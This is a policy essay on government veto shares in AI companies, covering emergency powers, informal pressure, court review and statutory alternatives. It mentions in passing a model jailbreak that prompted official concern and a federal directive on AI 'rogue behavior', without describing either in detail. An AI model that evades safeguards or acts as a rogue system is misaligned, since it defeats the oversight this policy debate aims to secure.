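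Chinese officials took veto shares even though they already had sweeping powers, which suggests the shares were not redundant. One explanation is that the shares let officials exert control with less economic damage. Halting Ant's listing and pursuing the wider crackdown frightened investors and wiped out a great deal of market value, whereas a director can object to a content policy at a board meeting without having either effect. This supports the argument that a standing veto makes intervention routine, where it was once occasional and costly.

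But the Chinese evidence cannot show how often this happens. There is no public count of the decisions that state-appointed directors have blocked, and companies that already obey regulators, licensing rules and Communist Party committees might have made the same decisions without those directors. The shares may also have been partly a signal that the crackdown was over and that officials would supervise the companies more predictably. Chinese courts also cannot easily overrule the government on such matters. An American president faces more legal risk in using emergency powers, so a veto share might be more useful to him than to Chinese officials.

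### Emergency powers are already routine

American officials use many emergency powers every day, contrary to the assumption so far that these powers are hard to use. The Defense Department uses Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least 300,000 times a year, or over 800 times a day. Officials routinely place DO priority ratings on the vast majority of the department's contracts when buying things, according to an industry guide from NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors. The act's purchasing program is also growing, from $496 million in fiscal year 2025 to $1.32 billion in 2026, according to the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself.

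Presidents also declare emergencies freely. More than 40 national emergencies were in force by 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration used the DPA in March to restart Sable's oil operations, in June to let munitions companies work together, and in October to support petroleum production. If invoking emergency law does serious political damage, that did not deter the administration.

These figures weaken the argument less than they seem to, because they don't show that officials can easily force a large American company to do something it strongly opposes. A contractor that receives a rated order usually wanted the contract anyway, and the companies involved in the 2026 measures also stood to gain from them. Most national emergencies support sanctions on foreigners. The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic but did not.

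The Fable directive is a better comparison, and it suggests that the burden on officials of intervening varies greatly. The directive was easy to issue because Commerce needed no other agency's approval, but its weak legal basis and the objections to it made it harder to maintain. If blocking a release by letter imposes a burden equivalent to only 10 points on the worked example's scale, a veto with no such burden moves the outcome from 50 to 40. If a long legal fight raises the burden to 50, the veto moves the outcome from 90 to 40. A veto share would therefore matter most where the government's existing powers are legally weakest, such as over a release to American customers only.

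### Influence without a share or an order

Governments can also influence companies without using any formal power. On August 7, 2025, President Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, after a senator had questioned Tan's ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later and kept his job. On August 22 Intel announced an agreement for the US government to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

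President Trump spent the week before Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO publicly calling for his return. He also phoned into a board meeting to argue for it, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). A White House spokesman said that Trump was "totally involved". Nvidia said that senior US officials' input to the board had made it confident the reinstatement posed no national security risk. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning how to bring Huang back.

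The government had no veto share in Nvidia, and no statute lets a president choose a chip company's chief executive. Even a veto share like the one in U.S. Steel would not have covered the decision. But Nvidia needed government licenses to sell its most advanced chips in China, so its directors had reason to care what the president wanted. No public report shows that anyone mentioned those licenses.

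The directors may also have wanted Huang back for their own reasons. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day of the announcement, so investors plainly wanted him. If the security concern was the main obstacle, the government's assurances may have helped the board do what it already preferred. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Trump overrode the company. It is good evidence, though, that a president can take part in a major corporate decision without owning a share or issuing an order. Applied to the worked example, this suggests that there may already be almost nothing to deter the government from intervening in a company that depends on it, in which case a veto share would change little.

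A veto would add more leverage over a developer that depends less on official favor. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite several explicit threats, and it kept most of its other business. A president could have called its board too, but the directors could have disregarded his request. They would have had to take it more seriously if the company had needed his consent for its next release.

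### Whether a narrow veto could reduce intervention

Supporters of a veto share can argue that it could make intervention more predictable. In 2026 AI developers faced an ultimatum, a blacklist, an export directive and informal requests to delay releases, and they could not know what would provoke the next intervention. A veto share limited to a short list of decisions, with fixed criteria for its use, might replace some of these ad hoc measures. Companies would know what the government cared about, and officials would have less need to use laws written for other purposes.

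The worked example supports this if the criteria are enforced. Suppose officials may refuse consent only when government testers find that a model can do one of several specified things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. They lose nothing by refusing on those grounds, but any other refusal breaks the agreement and loses them 50 points in litigation. The company then expects to get 40 points for a dangerous model and 90 for an ordinary one. With an unconditional veto, it would expect 40 for either.

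Criteria are difficult to write, though. When a member of Parliament asked in 1995 how the government would use its special shares, a minister replied that it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances" (Hansard, 1995). Those shares mostly concerned ownership, which is much more stable than the abilities of AI models. A fixed list of dangers could be out of date within a year. Negotiators could add a clause covering any other serious risk, but that would give officials back most of the discretion the list was meant to remove.

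The government would also keep its other powers. A developer that had passed every test in the agreement could still receive an "is informed" letter the next day. To get something in return for the share, the developer would need a promise that officials would not use export controls or purchasing bans against a model they had already approved. Lawson made a similar promise to BP when he agreed to leave the Britoil share unused, but he kept the share in case BP broke its word. An AI developer would have no comparable way to hold the government to its promise, and a later administration could decide that new evidence justified breaking it.

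Even a well-drafted veto could lead to more interventions because AI companies release models so often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each need consent for eight releases a year. Officials would make 40 decisions a year, and if they refused only one in 20, there would be two refusals. Commerce is publicly known to have ordered one model shutdown in 2026. Officials could also ask for something in return for each of the 38 approvals.

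The terms of the share could limit how routine intervention becomes. The agreement might require consent only for models above a certain level of capability, which would reduce the number of decisions. It could also count silence as consent after 30 days. Officials would then have to make a decision and put their names to it to stop a release, whereas a clause requiring their signature would let them stop it by doing nothing. This would restore some of the deterrent to intervening that a veto share removes.

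## Whether a standing veto makes intervention less visible

Requiring officials to sign a refusal creates a record, but someone outside the company and the government still has to see it. Voters can punish officials for a bad decision, Congress can change the law or cut off money, and courts can cancel an unlawful order, but each needs different information to act. A congressional committee can work from a classified letter, while voters learn only what becomes public, and a judge usually needs a decision that someone has challenged.

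### What the public, Congress and the courts learn

The table shows what each audience learns when the government uses one of these powers against a single developer and nobody leaks.

| Power | The public | Congress | The courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA order | Usually nothing about an individual order, though presidents often publish the broader decision behind it | A yearly report on the use of Title I | The order and any finding the act requires |
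| IEEPA order | The emergency declaration and the executive order | A report at once, then at least every six months | The order; judges can read classified evidence in private |
| "Is informed" letter | Nothing, unless the company or officials release it | Nothing automatically, but committees can ask for licensing information | Only whether Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
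| Supply-chain designation | No general notice | Notice to several committees, with reasons | The written findings |
| Veto share | The terms, if they are in a public charter, but not each refusal | Nothing, unless a law or the agreement requires it | Often no order to examine |

Confidentiality rules widen some of these gaps. The Export Control Reform Act generally forbids officials to publish licensing information. A similar rule covers what companies file with CFIUS, so when a share results from a foreign investment review, some information about it is confidential from the start.

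Much about the U.S. Steel share is nevertheless public. PublicSource worked from securities filings, and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* drew on the charter. The Federal Register published a letter from Trump (2025) about the share. The national security agreement behind the share was harder to access. The law firm Cravath relied on media reports and a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to describe the share in its summary of the deal.

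US securities rules require a listed company to report a change to its charter, usually within four business days, so investors would soon know if Anthropic had issued a veto share. No comparable rule specifically requires a company to report that an official has refused consent, or that it has dropped a plan because it expected a refusal. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under a central antifraud rule, and must point to a statement that the silence made misleading. A developer could therefore be liable if it blamed a delay on technical problems when the government had blocked the release, but might not be if it gave no reason.

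### How a refusal can leave no trace

Suppose a developer needs the government's consent to release a model. Before the board meets, the company's chief lawyer calls the official who will decide and is told that the government would have concerns. The chief executive then takes the release off the agenda. Because the company never asks for consent, the government never has to refuse it, and the board's minutes show no vote.

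Officials who only want to stop something can do it with a phone call, but a Defense Production Act (DPA) order is harder to keep out of writing. The military has to tell a supplier what it wants and by when, and the supplier needs a document to justify making other customers wait.

The public knows about the threat over the Granite City plant because the White House took credit for it. If officials had used the share to stop something popular, or to help a competitor, neither the government nor the company would have had much reason to mention it.

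Who holds the share also affects what outsiders can find out later. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from the Commerce Department, although it may withhold confidential business information. The act does not cover the president's immediate staff, whose records generally stay closed until at least five years after the president leaves office. Journalists would therefore find it harder to investigate a veto the president exercised personally than one exercised by an under secretary.

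### What a company gives up by agreeing

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk against the company's will, which gave two courts a decision to review. A company that has issued a veto share may have no such decision to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only final agency action, and an official's discouraging remark by telephone is not final. A department's formal refusal might qualify, but the president's would not, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the act. To challenge a refusal by the president, the company would have to argue that the president had violated the Constitution or had no legal power to act.

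Agreeing to a veto would also have weakened some of Anthropic's constitutional arguments. In *D. H. Overmyer v. Frick* (1972), a company had signed a clause that let a creditor obtain a court judgment against it without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the clause because the company had agreed to it knowingly, with a lawyer's advice, and had received something in return. Anthropic won its due process claim in California because the Pentagon had given it no notice before the designation. If Anthropic had signed a charter that let officials refuse consent without notice or reasons, government lawyers would have argued that it had waived that claim. Anthropic would also have struggled to argue that the government had taken its property, because it would have granted the veto itself.

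A company could claim it agreed under duress, for instance because officials were delaying permission to sell its main product. But courts rarely release a business from a contract because it faced a hard bargain, and the claim gets weaker the longer the company abides by the deal.

A developer would have a stronger claim if officials used the veto to punish speech. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit to punish their speech, even if it could deny the benefit for many other reasons. By the same reasoning, officials could not refuse consent to a merger because the developer's chief executive had criticized the president. The company would still have to prove that motive, which is difficult if officials never had to give a reason for refusing.

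### What the law on informal pressure still covers

The Supreme Court has long recognized that officials can censor without issuing an order. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed titles. He stopped selling them. The publishers sued, and the Court held that the commission was running a system of informal censorship, even though the distributor had technically been free to ignore the notices.

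The justices applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's power, the wording and tone of the message, whether it mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took it as a threat.

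A veto share would make coercion easier to prove in some respects. An official who can block a company's next release plainly has power over it, and the company would have good reason to treat a hint as a threat. But these cases protect only speech. If a developer gave in to a demand to drop a critic as a customer, the critic might have a good claim. A developer pressured into keeping a model off the market would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected expression, which is unsettled. A developer talked out of a merger or a move abroad would normally have no speech claim.

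Plaintiffs who win a ruling can still end up without damages. When Vullo's case returned to the appeals court, it held in 2025 that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

Outsiders also have difficulty proving what caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that two states and several social media users lacked standing to sue over their claim that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The plaintiffs had a large collection of the officials' messages, but they could not show that they faced future removals because of government pressure, since the platforms also had their own reasons to remove posts. A customer who knew only that a developer had postponed a model would have far less evidence.

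### Existing powers can be hidden too

Defenders of a veto share can answer that the government already uses its existing powers with little transparency. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published its June directive to Anthropic, the reason for it or its legal basis. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had taken its concerns about the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved in the Mythos rollout because big banks planned to use the model. Export control law does not designate the treasury secretary to handle such concerns. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026) there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

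Much of what the public knows about the 2026 disputes came out because Anthropic resisted or because its product disappeared. The company announced the June directive itself, and could hardly have hidden it after switching off models that so many people used. In the earlier dispute, Anthropic publicly explained which two uses it would not allow and why. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) cited an unnamed official for the news that the Pentagon had formally notified the company of its designation. The Pentagon set out its reasons in a court brief in May, after Anthropic had sued, according to Whitford's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

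The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Outsiders know much less about the Pentagon's talks with the developers that accepted its terms, and threats that worked quietly may have been common.

Even a public demand can have an unclear legal basis. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the AI task force called its October directive on rogue behavior "not optional" only weeks after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system of oversight.

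A veto share in a public charter has an advantage over private threats because everyone can see which decisions need government consent, so a reporter or a member of Congress knows what to ask about. There is no such list when officials can threaten a developer with an export letter or a canceled contract.

A standing veto makes the government's power more visible, but its use is probably harder to see. A developer that needs consent for each release has reason to stay on good terms with the official it will have to ask next time, so it is less likely to refuse in public the way Anthropic did in February.

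### What European judges required

In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice examined which terms make a veto share acceptable, though it was protecting cross-border investment rather than the public's right to know. The case concerned the Belgian state's shares in two energy companies, SNTC and Distrigaz, which owned pipelines and gas storage.

The companies had to notify the energy minister before they transferred these assets, used them as security or changed their purpose. The minister could object within 21 days if the plan harmed the national interest in energy. Two non-voting government representatives also sat on each board. They had four working days to ask the minister to annul a board decision that conflicted with national energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within another eight working days.

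The European Commission, which brought the case, argued that the rules were opaque and left the minister too much discretion. The court disagreed. Belgium did not require prior approval, so the companies kept control of their decisions unless the minister acted in time. The powers covered only strategic assets and certain management decisions about them, and the minister could intervene only when the country's energy policy was at risk. He also had to give formal written reasons, which a court could effectively review. Belgium said it had never used the powers, so the court approved rules that were untested in a real dispute.

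On the same day, the court ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Investors needed the economy minister's permission to own more than a certain part of the company, but Agence Europe reported that they did not know the criteria for getting it.

In 2003, Britain tried another defense for its share in the airport operator BAA, arguing that the restrictions came from ordinary company law and so were not government measures. The court rejected this because ministers had approved BAA's articles of association under a statute, and had therefore acted as a public authority. The ruling does not bind American judges, but a developer could use its reasoning to argue that a government does not become an ordinary shareholder by writing its powers into a charter.

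The U.S. Steel share would do badly under the Belgian standard, because the company needs consent in advance and the president does not have to give reasons for refusing.

### Adapting the safeguards to AI

If the permitted grounds for a veto are listed, outsiders can check a refusal against them. The Belgian ground, the national interest in energy, was broad, but it applied to a few physical assets that seldom changed hands. An equally broad ground would hardly limit officials if it applied to every model release. A list of specific dangers would work better, with a procedure for updating it.

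Written reasons would help a court most, as they did in Anthropic's California case. Officials who know a judge may read their reasons might write bland ones, but they would still have to commit to one account. They could put sensitive technical details in a classified annex and publish a summary.

Deadlines matter more for a model than for a pipeline. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under Belgium's 21-day limit, waiting for a decision could delay a developer by up to half that long. But companies under CFIUS review often restart the clock by withdrawing their notices and refiling, because they expect a refusal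 if they insist on an answer. A veto agreement would need to limit such restarts.

Requiring reasons and deadlines would not reveal a phone call that persuades a company not to request approval. To reveal such calls, officials would have to report to Congress every contact about a decision on the veto list, including requests that the company later withdrew. The Federal Communications Commission has a similar rule for many of its proceedings, requiring people who lobby it orally to file a summary afterward. Reports to committees could protect trade secrets, but the president's allies in Congress might ignore them, and opponents might be unable to discuss them publicly. The reporting requirement would also depend on officials disclosing the calls.

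An expiry date would let a developer seek better terms after seeing how officials used the veto. It would achieve little if the government could extend it alone, as the yearly renewals of IEEPA emergencies show. The agreement should end unless the company or Congress approves an extension, though a company that feared retaliation might approve one it did not want.

Independent review is the hardest safeguard to obtain by agreement. A contract cannot give a federal court jurisdiction that Congress has not granted, and the government is immune from many lawsuits unless Congress has allowed them. Litigation is also slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition against its exclusion, which could be longer than a new model's lead over its competitors. The parties could instead appoint a few technical experts with security clearances, whom neither side could dismiss, and give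 them two weeks to rule. But the government would have to agree to let the experts overrule it.

### A statutory power to block

Congress could impose all of these safeguards by law, without a veto share. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. According to Parekh (2026), in the AI industry newsletter *AI*, the government could block a model's release or an internal training run under the proposal. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh thinks the proposal comes close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

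A company under such a law would be in a stronger position in court than one that had issued a veto share, because it would not have agreed to the restriction and would have a formal decision to challenge. Anthropic had already called for "procedural, judicial, and structural" limits on an agency's discretion in the full version of its June 2026 policy framework.

A statute would not end quiet pressure, since an agency that can stop a training run can also get developers to comply with informal requests. Parekh compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Federal rules generally forbid banks to disclose what their examiners tell them, and similar rules could keep evaluators' findings from the public. Congress would have to decide how much of those findings to publish and whether to make the agency record its informal advice.

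Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that if models needed approval before release, companies' commercial incentives would pressure testers to finish quickly. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. A fixed schedule would also make intervention easier to see, because an assessment would be due even if the company had quietly abandoned a release.

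David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his criticism alongside Amodei's answer to holdouts, which is that only a legal mandate can ensure every company complies.

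The strength of the capture charge depends on which developers the law would cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the June framework, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Most startups would be exempt, which answers much of Sacks's objection. But a small company can also release a dangerous model, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that users can download and customize. If Congress extended the rules to those models, it would close a safety gap but strengthen Sacks's case.

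Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It already does much of the testing the law would require, so it would have less to change than some competitors. This is a good reason for Congress to set the thresholds itself and to watch whom the agency hires.

A veto share carries its own risk of capture. The government would negotiate it with one large company, probably in private and without giving smaller competitors a chance to comment. Officials who spent years approving that company's models might also come to see its success as their own and go easier on it than on a competitor they had never worked with.
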